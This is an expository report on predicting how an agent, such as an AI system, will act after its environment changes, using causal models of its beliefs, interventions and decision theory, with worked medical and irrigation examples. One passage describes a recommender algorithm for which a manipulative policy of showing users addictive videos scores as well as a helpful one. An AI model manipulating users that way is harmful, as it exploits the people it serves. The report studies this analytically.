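# Predicting an agent's policy after its environment changes, from a causal model of its beliefs

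## Causal models, interventions and the prediction problem

A causal model of an agent's beliefs describes mathematically which things the agent thinks affect which others, and how strongly. An observer who has such a model and knows what the agent wants can calculate which course of action the agent would think best. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The method is most useful when the environment changes, because the observer can make the same change in the model and calculate again.

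An observer has seen an agent's actions and their outcomes in one environment, and wants to predict what it will do in another where nobody has observed it yet. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem for AI systems, which may end up in situations that nobody could test thoroughly beforehand. Their running example is a system that recommends treatments. It does well with the patients it learned from, and a hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug. The observer could predict its new recommendations by extrapolating from its past ones or by working out why it made them.

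### Attributing beliefs in order to predict

Asking why brings in beliefs and goals, and it is not obvious that one may use such words for a system whose inner workings nobody has inspected. In *True Believers*, a well-known defence of doing so, Dennett (1981) compares several strategies for predicting what a system will do. Under the "physical stance", one predicts from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Under the "design stance", one assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Under the "intentional stance", one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Dennett's starting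 rule is to credit the system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has put within reach, and to require a special explanation for any false belief.

Dennett himself raised the worry that this works for anything, even the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe the lectern as a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The resulting prediction, that it will stay put, always comes true, but everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs to fit, so the description adds no predictive power. In chess, such a description does help with prediction. Perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, and someone who assumes the opponent wants to win can rule out the rest, even without knowing which move the opponent will make. Most of what Bellot and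 colleagues prove about prediction likewise concerns which decisions an observer can rule out.

They also give the example of a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that low temperatures cause food scarcity. Attributing this belief to bears helps an observer predict how they will act as the climate changes. Some field data fit. *Drivers of hibernation in the brown bear* reports the latest den entries in the warmer years, and *The seasonal sensitivity of brown bear denning phenology* reports that bears left their dens earlier when early spring was warmer than usual, though it cautions that the effect of climate is hard to isolate in observational studies. Other data, from a different species, fit less well. *Behavior in Free-Living American Black Bear Dens* reports that black bears in northeastern Minnesota enter their dens in September and October and do not stay active for garbage, bird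 feeders or supplemental food, as they should if they denned only because they expected to go hungry.

In an ordinary autumn, the cold, the short days and the shrinking food supply all arrive together. An agent observed for years could therefore hold any of several beliefs about which of them matters, and the observer can tell these beliefs apart only when one of the three changes without the others. So the observer has to specify what the agent believes causes what, not just what it believes occurs together. The standard mathematical object for this is a causal model.

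### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM), as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, has four parts:

- a set V of observed variables, the things the model is meant to explain;
- a set U of latent inputs, which nobody observes and which come from outside the model;
- a set F of functions, one for each observed variable, which compute its value from its direct causes among the other observed variables and from some of the latent inputs;
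- a probability distribution P(U) over the latent inputs.

All the randomness in the model comes from P(U). Once the latent inputs have their values, the functions determine everything else. The SCMs here also have no cycles, meaning that a chain of causes never leads back to the variable it started from, so one can always compute the variables one after another.

A model of a clinic from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this produces data. It has two observed variables, the treatment D (0 or 1) and recovery Y (1 if the patient recovers, 0 if not). The single latent input U is the patient's age, rescaled so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the model's one free constant set at 0.1, the functions are:

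- D = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise D = 0
- Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1 × D, otherwise Y = 0

The first line describes the physicians' habit of giving treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. The second line describes the biology of recovery. Patients younger than 0.4 recover on treatment 0, but only those younger than 0.3 recover on treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better.

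The model generates a patient by drawing an age, computing D, and then computing Y. A patient of age 0.2 gets treatment 1 and recovers, one of age 0.35 gets treatment 1 and stays ill, and one of age 0.9 gets treatment 0 and stays ill. Across the population, 30% of patients get treatment 1 and recover, 50% get treatment 1 and stay ill, 20% get treatment 0 and stay ill, and nobody gets treatment 0 and recovers. The clinic's records show these four percentages but no ages.

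### Conditioning and intervening

That reader will wrongly conclude that only treatment 1 works, although it is the worse treatment. The recovery rate is P(Y=1 | D=1) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 among patients on treatment 1, and P(Y=1 | D=0) = 0 among patients on treatment 0.

To find out what a treatment does, we have to change the model. An intervention, written do(D=0), replaces the function that sets D with the constant 0 and leaves the other functions and the distribution of ages unchanged. Everyone then gets treatment 0 and everyone younger than 0.4 recovers, so P(Y=1 | do(D=0)) = 0.4. The same operation with treatment 1 gives 0.3, so the ranking of the two treatments is reversed.

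In the first function, the oldest patients get treatment 0, so conditioning on D=0 selects patients whom neither treatment can help. Intervening to set D=0 gives treatment 0 to every patient, whatever their age. Age affects both the treatment and the outcome, and an unobserved common cause of this kind (a "confounder") is the usual reason P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) differ.

The probability of Y given that X has some value can differ from the probability of Y when an intervention sets X to that value. Suppose someone rolls two dice and reports their sum, X, and let Y be the difference between the dice. If X is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be 0 and P(Y=0 | X=2) = 1. Under the intervention do(X=2), the person reports 2 whatever the dice show. This doesn't affect the dice, so P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) = 1/6.

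The clinic is also enough to separate the three kinds of causal question that later sections need.

An *observational* question is about cases as they occur, such as what share of the patients on treatment 1 recovered. Anyone with the records can count this share, which is 37.5%. An *interventional* question is about what would happen if someone acted, such as what share of patients would recover if the clinic gave everybody treatment 1. That share is 30%, which is the result we would get from a randomised trial.

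A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. For example, would a patient who got treatment 1 and stayed ill have recovered on treatment 0? Patients with that history are between 0.3 and 0.8 in age. Those younger than 0.4, a fifth of the group, would have recovered on treatment 0, so the probability is 0.2. This probability is written P(Y_{D=0} = 1 | D=1, Y=0), where Y_{D=0} is the patient's recovery under do(D=0). No trial can measure it directly, because no patient goes through the same illness twice with different treatments. We can calculate it here because we know the model's functions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove that without the functions, for almost every SCM, observational data leave some questions about interventions open, and interventional data leave some counterfactual questions open.

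### Policies and expected utility

An agent usually observes some variables before it makes a decision. These variables are its *context*, C, and a *policy* is a rule π(d | c) that gives the probability of each decision d in each context c. The agent cares about one further variable, its *utility* Y, which Bellot and colleagues scale to run from 0 to 1. The expected utility of a policy is the probability-weighted average of Y when the agent follows that policy.

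Following a policy is itself an intervention. It removes whatever function used to set D and puts π there instead, so one writes the expected utility as E[Y | do(π)]. The agent sees the context before it decides, and the decision cannot change it, which means that the calculation splits up by context:

E[Y | do(π)] = Σ_c P(c) Σ_d π(d | c) E[Y | do(d), c]

The best policy therefore picks, in each context, a decision with the highest expected utility there.

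The clinic has no context, since age is hidden. The 2020 paper by Bareinboim and colleagues gives a richer example, in which D is a drug, Y is survival and C is hypertension. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Of these, 95% have hypertension, and none of the other patients do. With the drug, all of the resistant patients survive and none of the others do. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The physicians prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension and withhold it from the rest, except that one time in ten they do the reverse.

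In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. That comparison is as misleading as the one in the clinic, because most of the people who got the drug were resistant to begin with. Putting different policies into the model gives the survival rates that matter for a decision:

| Policy | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | 25% |
| Drug for nobody | 40% |
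| The physicians' habit | 44% |
| Drug only for patients with hypertension | 47% |

The last policy is the best one available. All patients with hypertension are resistant, so all of them survive with the drug and only 70% without it. Almost none of the other patients are resistant, and the drug would cut their survival from about 31% to under 2%.

Suppose an agent believes this model and wants patients to survive. An observer sees it prescribe the drug to every patient with hypertension and to nobody else. The agent then moves to a region where, as it knows, a very salty diet gives everybody hypertension. This change is the intervention do(C=1), one of several kinds of change that an SCM can express. In the new region, hypertension no longer distinguishes the resistant patients from the rest. Giving everyone the drug would save the resistant quarter of patients, while withholding it would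 save 40%, so the agent stops prescribing it. An observer who expected the agent to keep prescribing to patients with hypertension would have predicted a prescription for everyone.

The prediction was correct because the observer had the agent's model, which observers rarely have. Bellot and colleagues therefore distinguish two SCMs: M describes how the environment works, and M̂ is the agent's subjective causal model, from which its choices follow. They intend M̂ to represent the agent's behaviour and make no claim about what happens inside the agent. Dennett went further and held that having beliefs consists entirely in being reliably predictable in this way, but the mathematics does not depend on his view.

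A second agent believes that hypertension itself makes the drug work. In the old region, it expects the same survival rates as the first agent for every decision and every kind of patient, and it makes the same choices. In the new region, it prescribes the drug to everyone.

Dennett thought that this sort of ambiguity shrinks as systems get richer. A simple thermostat could equally be described as controlling the water level in a tank, but one that also detects shivering people and has the information that Winnipeg is cold in December fits far fewer descriptions. For human beings, he called the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible". He may be right about a creature observed in a great many situations. But watching the two prescribing agents for longer in the old region would not help to tell them apart, because they make identical choices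 there.

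## How a subjective causal model selects a policy

An agent chooses its actions using its subjective model M̂, while the environment model M determines their outcomes. An observer predicting the agent's choices therefore has to calculate with M̂, even where M̂ is wrong. Bellot and colleagues build both models from the same observed variables but let the mechanisms differ.

Bellot and colleagues define a belief as a probabilistic statement that follows from M̂. For example, if M̂ gives recovery a probability of 0.8 after do(D=1), then the agent is 80% confident that treatment 1 will lead to recovery. A belief in this sense can be very weak, and they remark that "credence" or "subjective probability" might be a better term. An SCM determines the answer to every observational, interventional and counterfactual question about its variables, so an agent described by one has beliefs about all of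 these, including the effects of actions that nobody has ever taken.

### Models of the world and models of beliefs

Researchers often draw decision problems as causal influence diagrams, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines as causal networks with two extra kinds of node. At a decision node, a policy picks an action given what the agent has observed, and a utility node measures how well the agent has done. A structural causal influence model adds functions and a distribution over latent inputs, but leaves out the function for the decision. Supplying a policy turns it into an ordinary structural causal model (SCM).

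*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model of this kind can describe either the world or what an agent believes about the world. It illustrates the difference with a story that philosophers have long discussed. Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are two different people, so he can't have run over the pedestrian in order to kill his uncle. We need Louis's model to explain what he was trying to do, and the model of the world to explain how his uncle died.

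The two uses also require different evidence. Roughly, Ward and colleagues hold that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. Someone with Bob's subjective model can calculate that he would not have lit the fire if he were getting the money anyway, but would still have lit it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. An observer without that model would have to arrange for Bob to get the money and watch what he does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. These conditions are demanding, and an agent with false beliefs about causes will usually not meet them.

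Other papers allow more complicated beliefs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own, possibly mistaken, model of the situation and of what the others believe. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) does not know which causal model is true, so she divides her confidence among many candidates and updates it as she intervenes and sees the effects. At any one moment, a single M̂ can still describe such an agent if her candidates agree on the causal order of the variables. This M̂ includes a latent input whose value determines which candidate is true.

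### The choice rule

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent chooses

arg max_π E_M̂[Y | do(π)]

where "arg max" means the policy, or policies, for which the expression is largest. The subscript says that the agent calculates expected utility with its own model. As before, expected utility splits up by context, so the agent can choose, in each context c, a decision d that maximises E_M̂[Y | do(d), c].

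This makes the problem much smaller. An agent with two possible decisions that observes ten yes-or-no variables could face 1,024 contexts. It has 2^1024 deterministic policies to choose from, a number with over three hundred digits, but it only needs to compare 2,048 expected utilities, two in each context.

Take an agent that looks after a field. It rains on half of all days (R), and a gauge (S) that reads wet or dry is right 90% of the time. The agent sees the gauge but not the rain, and decides whether to irrigate. Irrigating affects neither the rain nor the gauge. The utilities are:

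| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigate | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Do not irrigate | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If the agent thinks the probability of rain is p, its expected utility is 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) if it irrigates and p + 0.1(1 − p) if it doesn't. These are equal when p = 7/13, or about 0.54, and irrigating is better when p is lower.

After a dry reading, the probability of rain is 0.1, and the expected utility is 0.76 for irrigating and 0.19 for leaving the field alone. After a wet reading, the probability of rain is 0.9, and the expected utilities are 0.44 and 0.91 respectively. So the agent irrigates only on dry readings, which gives an overall expected utility of 0.835. Always irrigating would give 0.6, never irrigating 0.55, and irrigating only on wet readings 0.315.

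Suppose someone wired the gauge backwards before the agent first saw it, so that it is wrong 90% of the time. As long as the agent trusts the gauge, it will keep irrigating on dry readings and expecting 0.835, but it will get 0.315. An observer who used M to predict the agent's decisions would be wrong for every reading.

One can equally describe the agent as minimising expected loss. If the loss is 1 − Y, the expected loss is 1 minus the expected utility, so the policy with the highest expected utility (0.835) also has the lowest expected loss (0.165). Adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the choice, so Bellot and colleagues can scale any utility with an upper and a lower limit to run from 0 to 1. Other transformations can change the choice. For example, squaring the utilities in the table would lower the threshold for irrigating from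 0.54 to about 0.43.

### What ties leave open

The choice rule gives a unique prediction only if one decision is strictly best in every context. If the agent thought the probability of rain was exactly 7/13, irrigating, not irrigating and tossing a coin to decide would all be optimal. The rule also doesn't determine what the agent would do in contexts it considers impossible, because decisions in those contexts don't affect a policy's expected utility.

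When several policies tie for the highest utility, which one the agent adopts can matter a great deal to other people. Ward and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends videos to users who like either comedy or drama. The algorithm has access to each user's taste, and its utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Users watch any video that matches their taste or is addictive. A "helpful" policy of matching tastes and a "manipulative" policy of always showing addictive content therefore both achieve the maximum utility, as does any mixture of them. An observer who knew the algorithm's model and utility perfectly still could not tell which kind of video users would get.

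Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, deal with this by calculating an answer for every optimal policy and reporting the whole set. They model the British home insurance market with two firms, which charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. Switching firms costs a customer £38 in time and trouble, which exactly cancels the saving, so the 72% of customers who are willing to shop around are indifferent between switching and staying. Depending on how each firm's customers break the tie, 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of all customers switch. Weighting the four cases equally gives an average of 36%, but Hammond and colleagues have to assume the equal weights, because they don't follow from rationality alone.

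### One policy, many models

Agents with different models can also have the same optimal policy, like the two that prescribed the same drug, and this is a bigger problem for an observer. The agent in the field would follow the same policy if it thought the gauge was right 60% of the time, 99% of the time, or at any other rate above about 54%.

An agent can even be wrong about the direction of causation. In the model of an agent that understands the gauge, the weather is a fair coin toss, and the gauge copies it with a 10% chance of error. Another agent believes that the gauge causes the rain. In its model, the gauge reading is a fair coin toss, and the weather copies it with a 10% chance of error. Both models give the same joint distribution, whatever the agent decides:

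- wet reading and rain: 45%
- dry reading and no rain: 45%
- wet reading and no rain: 5%
- dry reading and rain: 5%

An agent needs only the probability of rain after each reading to apply the choice rule, and it can calculate this from these four percentages. Both agents therefore irrigate on dry readings and expect 0.835. They would disagree only about what would happen if someone tampered with the gauge or the weather.

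### Whether the model is inside the agent

A controller that follows a two-line table, opening a valve on a dry reading and shutting it on a wet one, waters the field exactly as both agents do, although nothing in it represents rain. It can still have a subjective model on the "as if" reading, which Bellot and colleagues adopt, because that reading requires only that the model correctly describe the agent's choices, however the agent arrives at them.

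The "as if" reading can still be tested against new choices. On a poster for their paper, Bellot and colleagues define the subjective causal model as one that describes the agent's choice of policy "in different scenarios", so it has to fit more than the choices already on record. Either of the two models implies that if the agent learns that cloud seeding will make it rain every day from now on, it will stop irrigating, even when the gauge reads dry. The controller will still open its valve on every dry reading, so it was a mistake to attribute beliefs about rain to it, although nobody could have discovered this while the weather followed its usual pattern.

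On a stronger reading, something inside the agent represents the rain, the gauge and the connection between them, and the agent uses this to decide. The two readings can give different answers even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes someone who is confused about bets on a coin and bets as if heads had a probability of 60%, although the evidence of past tosses leads them to assign it 40%. Some decision theorists define probabilities by the preferences they explain, so for them this person's probability is 60%. Others take probabilities to be real degrees of belief, which we can sometimes infer from their causes, such as what the person has been told, and sometimes can't infer at all. The 60% figure is probably better for predicting the person's bets tomorrow, unless somebody clears up the confusion first.

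*General agents contain world models* (2025) argues for something closer to the stronger reading, that an observer can recover a world model from the policy of a capable enough agent and so need not assume one. Its argument needs less evidence about preferences than the decision theorist Leonard Savage used to derive probabilities from them. Savage's agent has to rank all the available acts, while a policy reveals only the acts the agent likes best. But a model that an observer can compute from a policy need not exist as a separate component of the agent. If it did, an observer who could inspect it could check whether the agent thinks the gauge causes the rain before anybody touches the gauge.

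### Acts as causes and acts as evidence

The choice rule treats the gauge reading as evidence and the decision as an intervention. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) argues that an agent that acts on the world has to distinguish the two because they call for different changes in belief. A dry reading gives the agent a reason to think that it will not rain, but deciding to irrigate gives it no such reason.

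Suppose a neighbour has an identical field but no gauge, and studies the agent's records. On days when the agent irrigated, the average utility was 0.76, and on the other days it was 0.91. If the neighbour goes by these averages, he will never irrigate and his average utility will be 0.55, whereas always irrigating would give him 0.6. The days without irrigation went well because most of them were rainy, and the decision to irrigate has no effect on whether it rains.

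Causal decision theorists generalise from cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their central idea is that a good decision should bring about a good outcome, not merely provide evidence of one. They therefore evaluate a decision by E[Y | do(d), c], whereas evidential decision theorists use E[Y | D=d, c]. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives both formulas, which are written here in this report's notation. The evidential formula goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who wanted a theory that could do without causal relations, for the sake of economy. He defined the desirability of an act as the average desirability of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that the agent performs the act. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reproduces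 his version.

An evidential decision theorist need not make the neighbour's mistake. The neighbour has no gauge, so his decision is not evidence about the weather, and conditioning on it gives him the correct figures of 0.6 and 0.55. More generally, conditioning and intervening give the same answer whenever the decision depends only on the context and on randomness independent of everything else. The agent with the gauge also meets this condition, because once it has seen the reading, its decision is no further evidence about rain.

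The two theories can disagree when the decision is connected to the outcome in some other way. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing a thousand dollars. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

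Conditioning on the decision gives an expected 990,000 dollars for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, so an evidential decision theorist takes one. For a causal decision theorist, the decision can't change what is already in the box, so taking both is worth a thousand dollars more whatever the probability that the million is there. *Causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2016) presents the same argument for a prisoner whose twin faces the same choice between confessing and keeping quiet. Your choice won't affect your twin's, and you spend less time in jail if you confess, whichever your twin chooses.

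Critics of the causal theory object that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that it would be rational, before the prediction is made, to become someone who takes one box. Ellery Eells argued that evidential theorists should take both boxes too, because an agent who knows the beliefs and desires behind her choice already has any evidence about the prediction that the choice could give her. David Lewis and others objected that not every agent knows herself that well.

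A harder case for the causal theory is a man who will die if he is in the same city as Death at midnight. He can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is good at predicting which he will choose. As soon as he decides on one city, he has evidence that he would be safer in the other. His beliefs change as he decides, so neither choice stays optimal once he has made it.

In the choice rule, do(π) replaces only the function that sets the decision, so a prediction made earlier stays the same. The notation can be misleading because it looks as if the agent were choosing what kind of agent to be. MacDermott and colleagues also consider models in which the agent's decision rule is a variable and the prediction depends on it. Intervening on that variable also changes the prediction, and the best rule is then to take one box. They use this to represent functional decision theory, in which agents choose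 how they want every instance of their decision procedure to behave.

For an observer, which theory the agent follows matters more than which theory is rational, but the agent's choices may not reveal which one that is. An agent that takes one box may be reasoning evidentially from a correct model, or causally from a model in which its decision somehow influences what is in the box. Both give the same expected payoffs, 990,000 dollars for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. Bellot and colleagues' choice rule can fit the agent in either case, but in the first the observer has to attribute to it a causal belief that it doesn't hold.

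## How changes in the environment are written as interventions

Two agents with different causal beliefs can look after the field from the last section in the same way. The rain-first agent believes, correctly, that rain moves the gauge, while the gauge-first agent believes that the gauge causes the rain. To predict what each will do when the gauge breaks or the climate dries out, an observer makes that change in the agent's model and applies the choice rule again.

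### The shifted model

A variable's mechanism consists of its function and the latent inputs that feed into it. Bellot and colleagues define a shift σ on a set of variables Z as a change to the mechanisms of those variables that leaves every other mechanism as it was. The shifted model M_σ has:

- the same observed variables as M;
- the same functions as M, except that a new function f_{Z,σ} replaces f_Z for each shifted variable;
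- the latent inputs of M, plus any that the new functions need, with their probabilities.

The old latent inputs stay because other variables may still depend on them. In the clinic, do(D=0) removed age from the function for treatment, but age still determined who recovered.

An agent that knows about the shift chooses

arg max_π E_M̂[Y | do(σ, π)]

so it looks for the best policy in the shifted version of its own model. In each context c, it picks a decision d that maximises E_M̂[Y | do(σ, d), c]. The agent observes c after the shift has happened. A shift can therefore change how often a context comes up and also what that context is evidence of.

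### Kinds of intervention

An atomic intervention, do(z), fixes a variable at one value. Suppose the gauge jams on "wet" and both agents know it. If no latent input affects two variables at once, the probability of any combination of values v is a product with one factor per variable, P(v_i | pa_i), where pa_i stands for the values of that variable's direct causes. An atomic intervention deletes the factors of the variables it fixes:

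P(v | do(z)) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i), over all variables outside Z

This holds for every v that agrees with z, and any other v has probability 0.

In the rain-first agent's model, the product is P(rain) × P(reading | rain). Deleting the factor for the gauge leaves a 50% chance of rain. The agent expects 0.60 if it irrigates and 0.55 if it doesn't, so it irrigates. In the gauge-first agent's model, the product is P(reading) × P(rain | reading). Deleting the factor for the gauge leaves a 90% chance of rain, because the gauge now always reads wet. This agent expects 0.44 if it irrigates and 0.91 if it doesn't, so it doesn't irrigate.

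If the gauge had jammed on "dry", both agents would have irrigated. The rain-first agent would again have expected 0.60 from irrigating and 0.55 from not irrigating, and the gauge-first agent would have expected 0.76 and 0.19.

A soft intervention doesn't fix a variable's value but replaces its mechanism, substituting a new distribution P′(v_i | pa_i*), possibly with different direct causes, for the old factor. For example, if the climate dries out and it rains on only 10% of days, the new mechanism for rain needs a latent input to supply the randomness. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) gives a general method for this. A number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of everything else, and converted into a value using the desired distribution. In this example, it rains if the number is above 0.9.

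The rain-first agent keeps its belief that the gauge is right 90% of the time. After a wet reading, it calculates the probability of rain as

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

and irrigates, again for 0.60 against 0.55. It now irrigates whatever the gauge reads.

The rain-first agent had to change only one number in its model. A model of the same weather with the gauge as the cause would need three changes: the probability of a wet reading falls from 0.5 to 0.18, that of rain after a wet reading from 0.9 to 0.5, and that of rain after a dry reading from 0.1 to about 0.01. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that, with two variables, a learner with the correct causal direction adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause, as it is here.

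Calculating the effects of a soft intervention may require a new causal graph. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) deletes the arrows from the changed variable's old causes, adds arrows from its new ones, and computes the variables in an order that fits the new graph. The method requires that the new graph have no cycles and that the shift not give a variable values it could not take before, such as a gauge that starts reading "hail".

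Because cycles are banned, some soft interventions are valid in one agent's model but not in another's. Suppose someone seeds the clouds whenever the gauge reads wet, so that rain depends on the gauge. In the gauge-first agent's model, this only makes an existing connection more reliable, but in the rain-first agent's model the gauge already depends on the rain, so the intervention would create a cycle.

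Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, wanted to recover an unknown causal graph from an agent's choices, so they could not use interventions that presuppose the graph. They use *local interventions*, which apply a function f to whatever value the variable would otherwise have had:

P(v_i | pa_i; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa_i), over all values v′ with f(v′) = v_i

The new probability of a value is the sum of the old probabilities of all the values that f maps to it. If f is constant, this is an atomic intervention. f can also shift every value up by 5, or swap "wet" and "dry" to represent a gauge wired backwards. Specifying the swap doesn't require knowing what causes the readings, and the swap can't create a cycle because f takes no other variable as input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls such an instruction an "interventional", a replacement that may depend on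 the mechanism it replaces.

A mixture of interventions performs intervention σ_i with probability p_i, and the resulting distribution is the weighted average

P(v | σ*) = Σ_i p_i P(v | σ_i)

Richens and Everitt give the example of adding random noise to a variable, which is a mixture of interventions that move the variable by different amounts. In the field, the gauge might jam on "wet" on some days and work on others, without the agent knowing which. As jamming becomes more common, a wet reading becomes weaker evidence of rain. The rain-first agent starts irrigating on wet readings once the gauge jams on more than about 82% of days. Richens and Everitt use such switching points to recover a model.

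Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, write random changes of this kind as a matrix whose entry p_ij is the probability that value i becomes value j. They prove that for any two distributions of a variable given its causes, some matrix turns the first into the second. However, their proof lets the matrix depend on the values of those causes, which allows much more than relabelling. One fixed matrix can't turn a gauge that is right 90% of the time into a perfect one, because it treats a correct "wet" reading and a mistaken one the same way. Repairing the gauge is therefore a soft intervention on it that no mixture of local interventions on the gauge alone can reproduce.

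### What happens, what the agent hears and what it makes of it

So far, the agents have known about every shift. An observer has to distinguish the shift that happens in the environment, the shift the agent is told about, and the shift the agent's model represents, because these can differ. The agent makes its choices based on the shift its model represents, but the actual shift determines the results of those choices.

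If nobody tells the agent anything, its policy stays the same and only its results change. The table shows what each agent does after three shifts to the gauge and the average utility it actually gets.

| Shift | Rain-first agent, told | Gauge-first agent, told | Either agent, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed on "wet" | Always irrigates (0.60) | Never irrigates (0.55) | Never irrigates (0.55) |
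| Jammed on "dry" | Always irrigates (0.60) | Always irrigates (0.60) | Always irrigates (0.60) |
| Wired backwards | Irrigates on wet readings (0.835) | Irrigates on dry readings (0.315) | Irrigates on dry readings (0.315) |

The last two columns are identical. The gauge-first agent believes that rain follows the reading no matter what caused the reading, so no news about the gauge gives it a reason to change its policy. An observer who sees an agent keep its policy therefore can't tell whether it missed the news or heard it but has the wrong causal model.

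A false report can do more damage than a missed one. If the rain-first agent is told that a working gauge has jammed, it irrigates every day and gets 0.60 instead of 0.835. If the gauge really has jammed on "wet" and the agent isn't told, it loses only 0.05.

How an agent interprets a report depends on its causal model. Suppose both agents hear that it will rain on only one day in ten. The rain-first agent treats this as the soft intervention described above. The gauge-first agent might conclude that rain no longer depends on the gauge, in which case it will irrigate even when the gauge reads wet. Or it might conclude that the gauge will always read dry from now on, because in its model a dry reading leads to rain one time in ten. It then considers a wet reading impossible, so the choice rule doesn't determine what it would do if it saw one.

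Bellot and colleagues also consider reports that tell an agent only which mechanisms will change, and perhaps how often it will see each context, but not how the mechanisms will change. This can leave its best policy undetermined. Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate the missing information with a fair coin altered to land heads three times in four. Turning half of the tails into heads would do this, but so would turning all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails.

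Now suppose the gauge will read wet on three days in four. If someone has relabelled half of the dry readings as wet, the probability of rain is 63% after a wet reading and 10% after a dry one, and the rain-first agent should keep its old policy. If someone has relabelled all of the dry readings as wet and half of the wet ones as dry, the probabilities are 37% and 90%, and the agent should reverse its old policy.

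In models with several agents, Hammond and colleagues distinguish "pre-policy" interventions, which happen before the agents settle on their policies, from "post-policy" ones, which happen afterwards. They add variables to the causal graph for the mechanisms and the agents' decision rules. An intervention on a mechanism variable can change the decision rules too, while a post-policy intervention on the gauge changes only what happens under the existing rules. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to cases where each agent knows about some interventions and not others. For example, two farmers might share a gauge, but only one hears that it has jammed.

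Richens and Everitt study known shifts, and write the policy as π(d | c, σ) to show that it may depend on the shift σ. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment, and who can't experiment on them to find out its effects. They point out that adapting to a known shift is never harder than adapting to an unknown one, because the agent can ignore the information. Knowing the shift doesn't always make adapting easier, as the example of the gauge-first agent shows.

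### Agents that are unsure which shift has occurred

In practice, an agent often suspects that something has changed but does not know what. Ceriscioli and Mohan model this with a causal version of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of an agent that makes a series of decisions in a world whose state it only partly observes. They call the environment under a particular shift, or under no shift, a *domain*. The agent holds a joint belief b(s, σ), which is the probability that the world is in state s and that the shift is σ. After it takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

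b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o) / P(o | a, b) × Σ_s b(s, σ) T(s′ | s, a; σ)

Here T(s′ | s, a; σ) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ under shift σ. It is a product of the individual variables' mechanisms, with the ones that σ affects replaced. O(s′, o) is the probability of observing o in state s′. Dividing by P(o | a, b) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The agent can't in general keep separate beliefs about the state and the shift, because each observation is evidence about both. A wet reading makes rain more likely if the gauge works, but it is also a reason to suspect that the gauge has jammed.

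Suppose the rain-first agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the gauge jammed on "wet" last night, and it will not learn its utilities until the end of the season. A jammed gauge reads wet every day and a working one reads wet half the time, so each wet reading doubles the odds of a jam, and a single dry reading would rule one out. The odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 64 to 9 after six wet readings in a row. The agent still does not irrigate, because it puts the chance of rain that day at 55%. A seventh wet reading raises the odds to 128 to 9 and lowers the chance of rain to 53%, just under the threshold of 7/13 (about 54%), so the agent irrigates.

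An observer who knew the agent's initial 10% could have predicted the day of the switch. An agent that started with 1% would wait until the tenth wet reading to switch. The observer could not have distinguished the two agents by their choices before the gauge came under suspicion.

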